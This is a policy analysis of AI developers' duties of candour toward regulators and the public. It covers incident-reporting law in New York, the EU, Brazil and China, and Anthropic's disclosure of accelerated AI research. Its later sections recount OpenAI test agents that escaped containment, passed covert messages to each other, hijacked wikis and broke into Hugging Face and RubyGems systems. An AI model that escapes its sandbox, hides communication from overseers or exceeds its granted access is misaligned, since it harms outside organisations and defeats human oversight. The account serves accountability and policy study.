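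Suppose a company's engineers find logs on a Monday that strongly suggest that a thief has used a stolen copy of its model to disable a hospital's equipment, and that a patient has died. The company's lawyers then spend three weeks deciding whether the evidence is conclusive. New York's reporting deadline would probably have passed on the first Thursday. In California, the company could at least argue that it didn't discover the incident until the lawyers finished. New York's rule is closer to objective good faith, since it depends on what the facts would have led a reasonable company to believe.

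New York will also have a more specialised regulator. The law firm Fisher Phillips, in *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, reports that the Act creates an AI office within the Department of Financial Services to register developers, charge them fees, and issue regulations and guidance. The department already supervises banks and insurers, and it could use the guidance to explain what it expects developers to tell it.

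When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, she announced maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Attorney General enforces the Act, and IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* confirms that individuals cannot sue under it. The hospital patient's family would need another legal basis for a claim.

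### Europe's duty to cooperate

Article 53(3) of the EU's AI Act imposes a more general duty. It requires providers of general-purpose AI models to cooperate "as necessary" with the European Commission and national authorities when those bodies exercise their powers under the Act. This is probably the closest that any AI law in force comes to a duty of good conduct towards a regulator. But a company can only cooperate with something the authority is already doing, so it would be hard to read the article as requiring a developer to volunteer a test result unrelated to any current request or investigation.

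Article 55(1)(c) does apply without a request. It covers providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. These providers must track and document serious incidents. They must also report relevant information about them, including possible corrective measures, "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

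Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, so an honest but careless company can still be fined. Grounds for a fine include breaching Article 53 or 55 and supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request.

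The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to impose these fines only on 2 August 2026. Providers whose models were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Why "serious incident" fits models badly

The weak point in the European rules is the definition of what a provider must report. Article 55 applies to companies that provide AI *models*, but Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI *system*. The incident or malfunction must also lead, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

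A model is a component of a system, which is a product that someone can use. A hospital might buy a triage assistant from a software firm that built it on a frontier developer's model. If the assistant gives bad advice and a patient dies, the death fits the definition well, but the hospital and the software firm will find out first. The developer may never learn of the death, or that its model played any part in it.

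Other events are visible only to the developer. During training, a model may switch off the software that monitors it, or an outsider may copy its weights. The developer knows immediately, but there may be no finished system to malfunction, and nobody has yet suffered any of the listed harms. The definition was written for products in use, so it works poorly for accidents inside a laboratory.

The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, fixes some of this. According to Kodama and Chen, it gives a developer two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The cybersecurity category expressly includes the theft of model weights, even if nobody is injured. A developer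 that had to report a theft to the EU within five days might not have to report it to California.

The Code also requires more detail than California's "short and plain statement", which brings its reports much closer to a candid account. They must analyse the root cause, describe the chain of events, and set out what the company has done or recommends doing. The developer must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolution.

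Kodama and Chen list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of the Code's safety chapter, and say Meta declined to sign. The Act still binds Meta, but Meta must show compliance by other means and can argue from the Act's narrower definition.

### Good faith as a reason for leniency

The EU's most relevant use of the phrase is in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, which covers companies that sign the Code but do not carry out every commitment straight away. It states that the AI Office will "consider them to act in good faith" and help them comply, and will not necessarily regard them as having broken their commitments.

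A company gains this presumption in its favour by signing a form. The AI Office does not first have to find that the company has been honest. The Commission justified the leniency on the grounds that the Code had appeared only weeks earlier, on 10 July 2025, and that some measures, such as better cybersecurity, take time. That justification was weaker by August 2026. A company that still relied on the leniency could try to argue that the statement gave it a legitimate expectation, much as the widow from East Germany relied on West Berlin's promise of a pension. But EU courts generally protect such expectations only when an authority has given precise and unconditional assurances, and the words "not necessarily" are neither precise nor unconditional.

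The same document describes a bargain in which signatories are open about what they do. In return, the Commission will concentrate on checking that they follow the Code, and they benefit from "increased trust". Companies that do not sign may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. A signatory can withdraw at any time, but it then loses the easier treatment.

The AI Act itself also refers to good faith, in a provision on regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised programmes for testing new AI systems. Under Article 57(12), authorities may not fine a participant for breaching the Act if it keeps to the agreed plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. A company that ignores the guidance loses this safe harbour, but it can be fined only if it has also broken another rule. The provision was not written for frontier models, but a similar safe harbour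 for candid reporting would be easy to draft.

### Good faith as a principle in Brazil and China

Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023, which is still before the Chamber of Deputies, would make good faith a duty. Article 3 of the original text says that those who develop, deploy and use AI systems *observarão a boa-fé e os seguintes princípios*, or "shall observe good faith and the following principles". Good faith comes before the list of principles and is grammatically separate from it.

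The formula comes from Brazil's general data-protection law of 2018, where Article 6 applies it to the processing of personal data. The law already binds AI developers that process personal data in Brazil. Its penalties apply to breaches of its rules in general, so a company could in theory be fined for handling data in bad faith. But the data-protection authority's first fine, imposed on a small company in 2023, relied on more specific provisions, and a regulator that can prove a breach of those has little reason to test a vaguer rule.

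The AI bill follows the same design. As originally drafted, it would allow fines of up to 2 per cent of a company's revenue in Brazil, capped at R$50 million per infringement, for breaking any of its rules. The authority would also have to consider the offender's good faith when setting the penalty, so good faith is both a duty and a ground for leniency. A separate article would require suppliers and users of AI systems to report serious security incidents.

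If Congress passed this text, Brazil would have, at least on paper, a free-standing duty of good faith with a penalty for breaching it. No AI law now in force appears to impose such a duty. A Brazilian regulator would still have to explain what good faith required of a company that had broken none of the bill's specific rules.

China already has a similar principle in force. Article 4 of its 2022 provisions on recommendation algorithms, the software that decides what users see on shopping, news and video services, requires providers to follow several principles, including *chengshi xinyong*. Translators usually render this as "honesty and trustworthiness", but it is also the traditional term for good faith in Chinese contract law. The article that sets out fines does not include Article 4 among the provisions whose breach can lead to one.

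The Chinese provisions punish dishonesty towards the regulator separately. Providers whose services can influence public opinion must file details of their algorithms with the authorities. If a provider obtains its registration by hiding relevant facts or submitting false material, the authorities can cancel the registration and, in serious cases, fine the provider up to 100,000 yuan, or about $14,000. The provisions cover recommendation services, so they would apply to a frontier model only if a company used it in one.

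### A "morally binding" promise

The American federal government has chosen pledges over statutes. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page agreement on frontier models. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the term Trump now prefers for AI.

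Mascellino summarises its four points. Each company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that stop them from breaking into other systems. An internal team should check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent outside auditor should also assess the controls. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company acts on them.

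A company that followed this sensible list would know much more about its own models and would find it harder to claim that it had been unaware of a danger. But under these four points the information goes to the company's board, and none of them commits the company to tell the government or the public what the auditor found.

Earlier pledges went further in addressing candour towards the state. In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, promised the Biden White House to work towards sharing information about dangerous capabilities with governments. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, provide for sharing details with trusted bodies, including a company's home government, when those details are too sensitive to publish. Both pledges were voluntary and left the companies considerable discretion over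 what to share.

Trump called the 2026 agreement "morally binding". It sets no penalty and creates no new regulatory requirements, and Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump compared the agreement to a constitution and was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the text allows that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time.

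A voluntary promise can still have legal effects. American consumer-protection law prohibits deceptive business practices, so a company that publicly promised independent audits and then skipped them could face a claim that it had misled its customers. The Federal Trade Commission is the main federal agency that brings such claims. Duball observes that Trump left the agency out when he listed those that would deal with misuse of AI. A company that had never signed a pledge would not face this risk, because the claim depends on a misleading promise.

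### Where developers have no duty to report

Outside California, New York and the EU, few laws specifically require frontier developers to report incidents. The United States has no such federal requirement. Britain has relied mainly on voluntary cooperation with its AI Security Institute. Canada's proposed AI law lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

Two Asian laws come closer to requiring good faith and candour. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 requires companies to cooperate with the government's AI measures, but it has no penalties. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators of the largest systems to set up arrangements for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. These operators must give the government the results of their safety work, but the Act as passed sets no general deadline for reporting each incident.

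Older laws fill some of the gaps. Under the EU's data-protection regulation, for example, an organisation must normally notify the authorities within 72 hours of learning that someone has gained unauthorised access to personal data it holds. But if a frontier model breaks into a hospital's patient records, this duty falls on the hospital, which may not know that an AI model was involved even if the developer has logs showing it.

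## What would candid disclosure of dangerous capabilities require?

The AI laws now in force require particular reports, but a developer may learn something that none of those reports covers. A duty of candour could fill this gap, but lawmakers would have to decide what a developer must disclose, to whom, how soon, and what it must do when an earlier statement turns out to be wrong. The Canadian *Bail* test is a useful starting point, though only by analogy. Its three elements are one party's knowledge of the information, the information's decisive importance, and the other party's inability to discover it or reliance on the first party to disclose it.

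### What a developer would have to disclose

The most obvious thing for a company to disclose is a dangerous capability it has found. A regulator learns little from being told only that a model can carry out cyberattacks. It also needs to know how often the model succeeded, what tools and access the testers gave it, how much each attempt cost, and whether the safeguards were on. A model that breaks into a network once in fifty attempts, starting with a stolen password, is a much smaller problem than one that succeeds every time with no initial access.

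Readers also need to know which tests the company did not run. If a long safety report covers hacking and chemical weapons but leaves out biology, many people will assume that biology raised no concern. The company may simply have had no biologist available, which it could say in one sentence.

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found a practical way to expose such gaps when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) includes a similar checklist for Anthropic to confirm the facts that the review depends on. A company can leave a fact it wants to hide out of its own report, but if asked about it directly, it has to admit the fact, refuse to answer or lie.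 Such checklists can still miss facts that nobody thinks to ask about.

Candid disclosure also requires developers to report doubts about their tests. By February 2026, Anthropic's models had become too capable for its tests of whether they could automate AI research, so the company's risk report that month based its finding mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR (2026) noted this and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion, partly because of the survey's sample size and framing. METR could make that criticism only because Anthropic had disclosed the basis for its conclusion. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists some of the company's doubts, including that its models might have stronger hidden abilities, and recognise tests more often, than it believes.

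A developer would also have to say what it does with models it has not released. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) considers the day a model became available to most Anthropic employees one of the most useful dates in METR's later work on the company. Someone who watches only public launches misses the period when an unreleased model is already helping to build its successor.

Without some limit, developers would overwhelm the regulator with logs, much as American patent applicants overwhelmed examiners with documents. A sensible limit is to require disclosure only of facts that could change what the recipient might reasonably do. Even a regulator that cannot block a release can ask for more tests, warn hospitals and banks, or send someone to inspect. A result is worth reporting if it would make a careful official consider one of those steps, which a two-point gain on a hacking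 quiz would not.

### Lies, half-truths, silence and mistakes

Suppose a company's testers have a new model attack a copy of a bank's network. It makes no progress in an hour, but takes control of the payment system in a day.

If the company tells the regulator that the model failed every attempt, it is lying. If it writes that the model "did not breach the network in our standard one-hour test", it is telling a half-truth, because the sentence is accurate but will mislead almost any reader.

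A company that discloses nothing has made no false statement. Its silence is wrongful only if it had a duty to speak, so a duty to inform would make the most difference in such cases.

Now suppose a software fault had cut the model off from its tools during the day-long test. The model fails, and the company sincerely reports that the model cannot attack banks. Objective good faith depends on whether competent testers would have noticed the fault. If they would not have, the company has made an honest mistake and has done nothing wrong so far. But it does wrong if it discovers the fault in June and lets the report stand.

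The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) recounts how Anthropic disclosed a gap in its automated filters against help with known chemical and biological weapons, which the company had not noticed for eleven months. In its August report, Anthropic also revised its earlier rating of the risk upwards, though not above "low". The AI blogger Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praised the company for revealing alarming things that it did not have to disclose, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Readers of a voluntary report cannot check that presumption, however forthcoming the report seems.

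### Timing, recipients and corrections

Developers may need weeks to be sure what a model can do. Under New York's incident rule, the reporting period starts when a company has reason to believe an incident has occurred, and the same approach would suit capabilities. The company could send a short provisional note within days of a worrying result, then a full account after repeating the test. It should also tell the regulator before giving the model to all its staff or to customers, because the regulator has fewer options afterwards. Brinsa argues that when models help build their successors, the delay before disclosure becomes the only period in which anyone outside the company could intervene.

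Others can sometimes make better use of a disclosure than the regulator can. If the model broke into a system through a flaw in a particular program, the program's maker can fix the flaw. A hospital's IT staff can act on a warning that a certain kind of attack will soon become easy to carry out. The hospital's patients can do almost nothing with that warning, but they have an interest in knowing whether the AI developer's public assurances are true.

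Developers need to keep those assurances accurate. A claim on a company's website continues to influence people for as long as it stays there, even after it stops being true. A developer that learns a claim is false should correct it for the same audience and about as prominently. A correction on page 140 of a technical report will not reach people who read the original claim on the home page.

### One test result, several answers

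A developer states on its website that its safeguards are enough to prevent serious cyberattacks with its models. In April it tests a new model, due for release in June, on a copy of a well-defended corporate network. With the safeguards switched off, the model breaks in without help in seven of ten attempts.

The company ran the test, so it has knowledge. In *Bail*, the soil report was of decisive importance because it would have changed the builders' negotiations. A regulator is not negotiating, so the nearest equivalent is whether a reasonable regulator would have acted differently. Here it surely would have, at least by asking for the logs. The regulator also cannot examine a model that exists only on the company's computers, and it has some reason to rely on the website. All three elements are present, so the company should tell the regulator in April.

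The company's position towards the public is less clear. The test showed what the model can do without safeguards, but the claim on the company's website is about the safeguards themselves. They may hold, but the company made the claim with weaker models in mind, so it should test the safeguards on this one. If they fail, it has to fix them or withdraw the claim before the release.

A developer may have only weak evidence of a dangerous capability. Suppose its model broke into a system only once during testing, and a tester suspects that a colleague had left a password in a file. The developer does not yet know whether the model has the capability, but it should repeat the test promptly, because the duty to inform in *Bail* covers presumed as well as actual knowledge. The developer's reaction is also good evidence of how seriously it took the result. If it rushed to lock away the model's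 weights after one break-in, it would struggle to argue that the result was too weak to mention. It should send the regulator a provisional note that includes the tester's doubts, but a public announcement would be premature.

**If the regulator has its own testers.** The third element is weaker because the regulator can find out more for itself, but how much weaker depends on its access. METR could query Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten business days, but METR (2026) still based its assessment largely on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview. Such limited access, like the subcontractor's digging in *Bail*, does not replace what the other side's specialists know. The developer could reasonably stay silent only if the regulator's testers had the same version of the model, without safeguards, and enough time and computing power to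 find what the developer found. The developer must also have given them no reason to expect that it would report such results itself.

If the company never releases the model, its customers have no decision to make about it, and the claim on the website remains true if it refers only to products. The regulator still has reasons to care, because someone could steal the weights, or the model could attack outside systems from within the company. The regulator is also least able to discover the capability itself in this case, since nobody outside the company can use the model. The company should give the regulator the full result, but it could tell the public only that it has an internal model with serious hacking ability.

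### Reasons to withhold

Disclosing some facts would help attackers. If a model exploited an unknown flaw in common software, for example, publishing the steps would show criminals how to do the same. Security researchers already handle such flaws by telling the software's maker privately, allowing time for a repair, often 90 days, and then publishing. This justifies withholding the method for a while, but rarely justifies hiding the fact that a model found the flaw. A regulator with poor computer security might expose the files it receives, so its inspectors could read the most sensitive material at the company's offices.

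Trade secrets are a weaker reason to withhold information, at least from a regulator. Drug companies routinely give medicines agencies confidential details of how they make their products, and an AI developer can ask for the same confidentiality. A bad test result does not become a trade secret merely because disclosing it would hurt sales.

The most difficult objection to disclosure is that it may speed up competitors. If a developer reveals that a new training method greatly improved its model's hacking, a rival with looser safeguards may copy the method, and the disclosure will have spread the danger. But withholding the method also protects the developer's commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell which purpose mattered more. One check is whether a competent rival who read the redacted passage would immediately do anything differently. A rival often would after reading a description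 of a training method, but usually not after reading an estimate of how dangerous the resulting model is.

### The full account and the summary

These reasons mostly count against telling the public or competitors, so the natural solution is tiered disclosure, which gives the regulator the full account and the public a summary. Kolt and colleagues published an early design for such a system in 2024. Three of the ten authors were on Google DeepMind's staff or did the work there.

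Under Kolt and colleagues' Responsible Reporting framework, government bodies would receive all the reported information, including descriptions of current and upcoming training runs. Independent experts and other developers would receive only the parts about risks and safeguards, such as test results, evidence of dangerous capabilities, and incidents, including near misses. Developers would have to contribute information to receive any, which would give them a reason to join. The government bodies would need secure systems, technical skill, legal authority and enough independence to act impartially. Kolt and colleagues expect governments to take considerable time to put all this in place, and suggest sending cyber and biological findings to specialist agencies.

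The framework is weakest where it separates information about how a company builds its models, which only governments would see, from information about risk, which competitors would see too. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the two overlap, since a technique for making a model safer may also make it more capable. Evidence that AI is speeding up a company's research is even harder to classify because it is both a warning and a commercial secret. The framework also does not include the general public among its recipients, so a public summary would need its own rules.

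At a minimum, the summary should state the same conclusion as the full account, with the same degree of doubt. It should also show where the company removed something and why, and an outsider should compare the two versions. Anthropic has already allowed this kind of comparison. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerned Claude Opus 4.6, METR read an unredacted version of the report that included five passages withheld from the public.

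The value of such a check depends on its terms. Anthropic could edit METR's summary of the Mythos 5.1 evaluation. It could also veto or redact *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), though it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. In November 2026 METR published work under better terms. Anthropic could still redact confidential information, but METR could tell readers about the redactions and whether the findings depended on what was missing.

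### Anthropic and the factor of two

That work concerned a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company can meet the threshold if it sees, or expects to see, AI capabilities improving at twice the baseline pace, and automated research is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the change. At that point the policy plans for measures such as recording critical development activity and using AI to watch for dangerous behaviour by insiders, whether humans or AIs.

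Anthropic's public report of 14 August put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Anthropic also gave METR a private version. According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined Anthropic's internal training data and scores for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. It published two documents on 5 November. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. METR roughly estimated that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the increase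 by October. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could accelerate other developers.

The other document was METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. It also judged that the public report understated the acceleration. One indicator in the private version implied a factor of 1.97, and METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

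Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public during this period. In its first filing for investors, on 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had happened before. On 10 November it announced in another amendment that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

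Several points count in Anthropic's favour. Its August statement matched its central estimate, and Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking Anthropic had not met the threshold by mid-July. The November decision was based on forecasts, so it does not show that the August report was wrong. Outsiders know about the private wording only because Anthropic let METR read and discuss it. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the report at all.

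A court applying objective good faith would probably start by comparing the public and private August versions. The threshold was a factor of two, so readers of the public report most needed to know whether Anthropic might already have passed it. Anthropic thought this was plausible but left it out. The company could reply that the public wording was not slanted, because in the private version it also described its estimate as more likely too high than too low. That reply is a fair answer to an accusation of bad intent, but it is less convincing under an objective standard because readers still came away more certain than the company was. The public record supports a reasonable argument that the August statement was a half-truth, though it shows no lie.

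The court would then have to examine the redactions one by one. Details of a training method could help a rival. The sentence about possibly exceeding a factor of two seems much less useful to a rival, so protecting against competitors would be a weak reason for Anthropic to have withheld it. The court would also want to know who had seen the full evidence. METR had seen a great deal of it, but METR cannot order a company to do anything, and it admitted that its readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Mowshowitz urged Congress to obtain the full report.

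Timing would be the hardest point to judge. The threshold covers expectations, so the judgment depends on when Anthropic's managers began to expect a doubling. On 2 November the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and eight days later it said that it had. Anthropic was very quick to disclose this if its forecasts changed in that week, but slow if they had pointed to a doubling since September. The filing does not specify which future models Anthropic had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them, and the redacted evidence includes its forecasts for future models.

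## How did AI developers treat regulators and the public after the incidents of 2026?

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all got into other organisations' computers during testing. Computer break-ins leave dated logs, so their timing is easier to establish than when a company began to expect something. The public record, most of which concerns OpenAI, shows fairly well who told whom afterwards and, in several cases, whether somebody had to ask first. No court has applied a duty of good faith to any of these events, so they can only be judged under that standard by analogy.

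### Who discovered the attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. On 16 July it announced that an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little human direction, had broken into its systems. The company did not know whose agent it was and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI came forward five days later.

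OpenAI gave its own chronology in a technical report of 26 August. It had been testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. On 8 July some agents got out, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI learned of the break-in from Hugging Face's announcement and got in touch on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity at OpenAI. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, contacted Hugging Face, and realised that both companies were investigating the same event. OpenAI told the public the next day.

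The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* gives a less flattering account. It says OpenAI claims to have learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. OpenAI's version is that its own alert started the investigation and Hugging Face helped to confirm the link. The difference matters more for the quality of OpenAI's monitoring than for its candour, because once OpenAI had evidence, it told the victim the same day and the public a day later. It also reported the attack to the EU's AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. These disclosures would pass an objective good-faith test.

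### The warnings before July

OpenAI had earlier chances to notice that something was wrong:

- **May:** Agents in training began leaving each other messages on an internal server. By 26 May some had used the server to reach the internet. Around that time an internal team saw an agent using the message board, as well as some of the forbidden internet access.
- **27 June:** After an alert, staff traced suspicious activity to a hacking test. The people on call advised that the test did not have to stop.
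- **5 July:** The server had failed overnight, and staff found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and made some repairs. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, the day before the agents escaped.

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not see the significance of the messages at the time. It concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". If its account is true, OpenAI was not being dishonest in July, and that would be enough to meet a test of subjective good faith.

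An objective test would also cover what OpenAI should have known. On 26 May, agents used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack, but Hugging Face would surely have wanted to know, and anyone who had read the relevant logs in May could have told the company. Expert witnesses would have to address whether a competent developer would have read those logs, which depends partly on how many millions of lines a laboratory produces each day.

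### What outsiders could check

OpenAI released details slowly at first. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions on 23 July because the company was still investigating. The next day OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. Hugging Face's chief executive asked for "radical transparency", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI published the report 36 days after its first announcement. That delay was reasonable, because the company had to reconstruct what hundreds of agents did and early details are often wrong.

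OpenAI also let outside investigators work at its premises for six days, as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, the evaluator that also reviewed Anthropic's reports, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored, whereas early reports held that the agents were trying to steal the answers. This difference suggests that the investigators had seen more than a tidy summary. They also state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say otherwise.

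The investigation covered only 7 to 13 July, a period set by OpenAI, according to a blog post by Greenblatt (2026). That excludes the warnings in May and June and everything the company did after the attack. The investigators also studied the agents, not the staff, so their work gives no independent check on who at OpenAI noticed what, and when, which a court would most need to know. METR has itself called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

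### RubyGems and the German wiki

On 12 May, the team behind RubyGems, a public registry of software written in the Ruby programming language, announced that it was dealing with a "major malicious attack". It had already spent hours on the problem and suspended new registrations. Four months later, Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx, who do not work for RubyGems, published evidence that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

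Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, was most persuaded by the attack's resemblance to an incident that OpenAI had already acknowledged, in which its agents had taken over disused wikis to send each other messages. The researchers who reported the attack said that OpenAI had never told RubyGems it was responsible. According to Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack*, OpenAI at first said little more than that it was looking into their report. Euractiv reported that OpenAI then said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, but that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws.

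Willison suggests that OpenAI stayed silent either because it still could not find the attack in its own logs after the Hugging Face affair, or because it knew about the attack and chose not to tell RubyGems. Knowingly keeping quiet would fail any version of good faith. Not finding the attack might also fail the objective version, because RubyGems had announced the attack in May and, from July, OpenAI had strong reason to search its old logs for other victims.

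A third possibility is that OpenAI knew of the activity and thought it harmless. This would be a weak excuse, since the people who had to close their registrations were better placed to judge the harm. The decisive fact is when someone at OpenAI first linked the RubyGems activity to its agents, and that date is not public.

The European Commission confirmed to Euractiv in September that OpenAI had filed no formal incident report about RubyGems. OpenAI has a respectable legal argument that it did not have to, because the AI Act's definition of a serious incident requires serious harm, and a pause in new registrations is hard to fit into that definition. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, points to an exemption for testing before a product reaches the market, which raises doubts about whether OpenAI had to report even the Hugging Face attack. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act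 Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that it did, but that the duty may not cover future incidents.

A company that sincerely and reasonably reads a duty narrowly is not acting in bad faith. But a company unsure whether it must report can send a short note saying so. The Commission has made this easier by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. By the time the Commission commented on RubyGems, the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI. A note would have been most useful before the researchers published, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company had anything to put in it.

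News reports differ on whether OpenAI reported the German wiki incident. Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported that incident either. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, citing Reuters, says a Commission spokesman confirmed that the company had filed a report but refused to say when. The agents took over the wiki in the spring, and outside researchers exposed them in early September. A report filed in June would count strongly in OpenAI's favour, but one filed after the researchers had published would count for very little.

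OpenAI's general defence, which PYMNTS reports from Reuters, is that the industry has no established standard for disclosing this kind of behaviour. That is fair for odd behaviour inside a laboratory, but much less convincing when the behaviour affects someone else's computers, because the security industry has long had a custom of telling the people affected. OpenAI followed that custom in July. One day after finding that agents had taken over its internal server, it told the maker of the server software about the flaw they had used. It could have notified RubyGems under the same custom.

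### A hundred notices

OpenAI became more forthcoming in September, when it disclosed further cases and announced an internal framework meant to speed up its reporting. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that it had also sent notices to 100 outside organisations by 30 September. By then, its models were also known to have gained unauthorised access to government websites in Australia and the United States.

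OpenAI notified an organisation if a model had bypassed its security controls, had otherwise harmed its website or service, or "may have impaired the availability of an online service". OpenAI deserves credit for including "may", because owners then hear about possible harm before anyone has proved it. These criteria would satisfy an objective standard for what to disclose and to whom, but they don't specify how quickly OpenAI should notify owners. Some of the known activity dates from the spring, so some owners may have waited for months.

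OpenAI published the figure of 100 notices on the same day that California served it with a subpoena. Preparing that many notices takes more than a day, so the subpoena itself can't have caused them. But the state had already opened its investigation and the researchers had already published, so it is hard to know how many notices OpenAI would have sent without that scrutiny.

### California's allegations

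On 16 November, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The suit relies on public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Its claims are so far only allegations.

Some of the allegations against OpenAI are about safety and would matter even if it had been perfectly open. The most important allegation about candour towards the public is that OpenAI gave assurances of strict control and constant oversight during its experiments while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. If OpenAI did give these assurances, the events of 27 June and 5 July were good reasons to check whether they were still true.

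The state also says OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

How serious the gap is depends on what the other 50 or so incidents were. An agent that briefly opened a forbidden web page and an agent that broke into a health database might both count as losses of control. The 100 notices don't show how serious the undisclosed incidents were, since one incident can affect many organisations and another can affect none. If those incidents were minor, OpenAI could have said in one sentence that there were about 50 more and described them in general terms. It told a half-truth if it presented the 27 as a complete list, but probably not if it presented them as examples.

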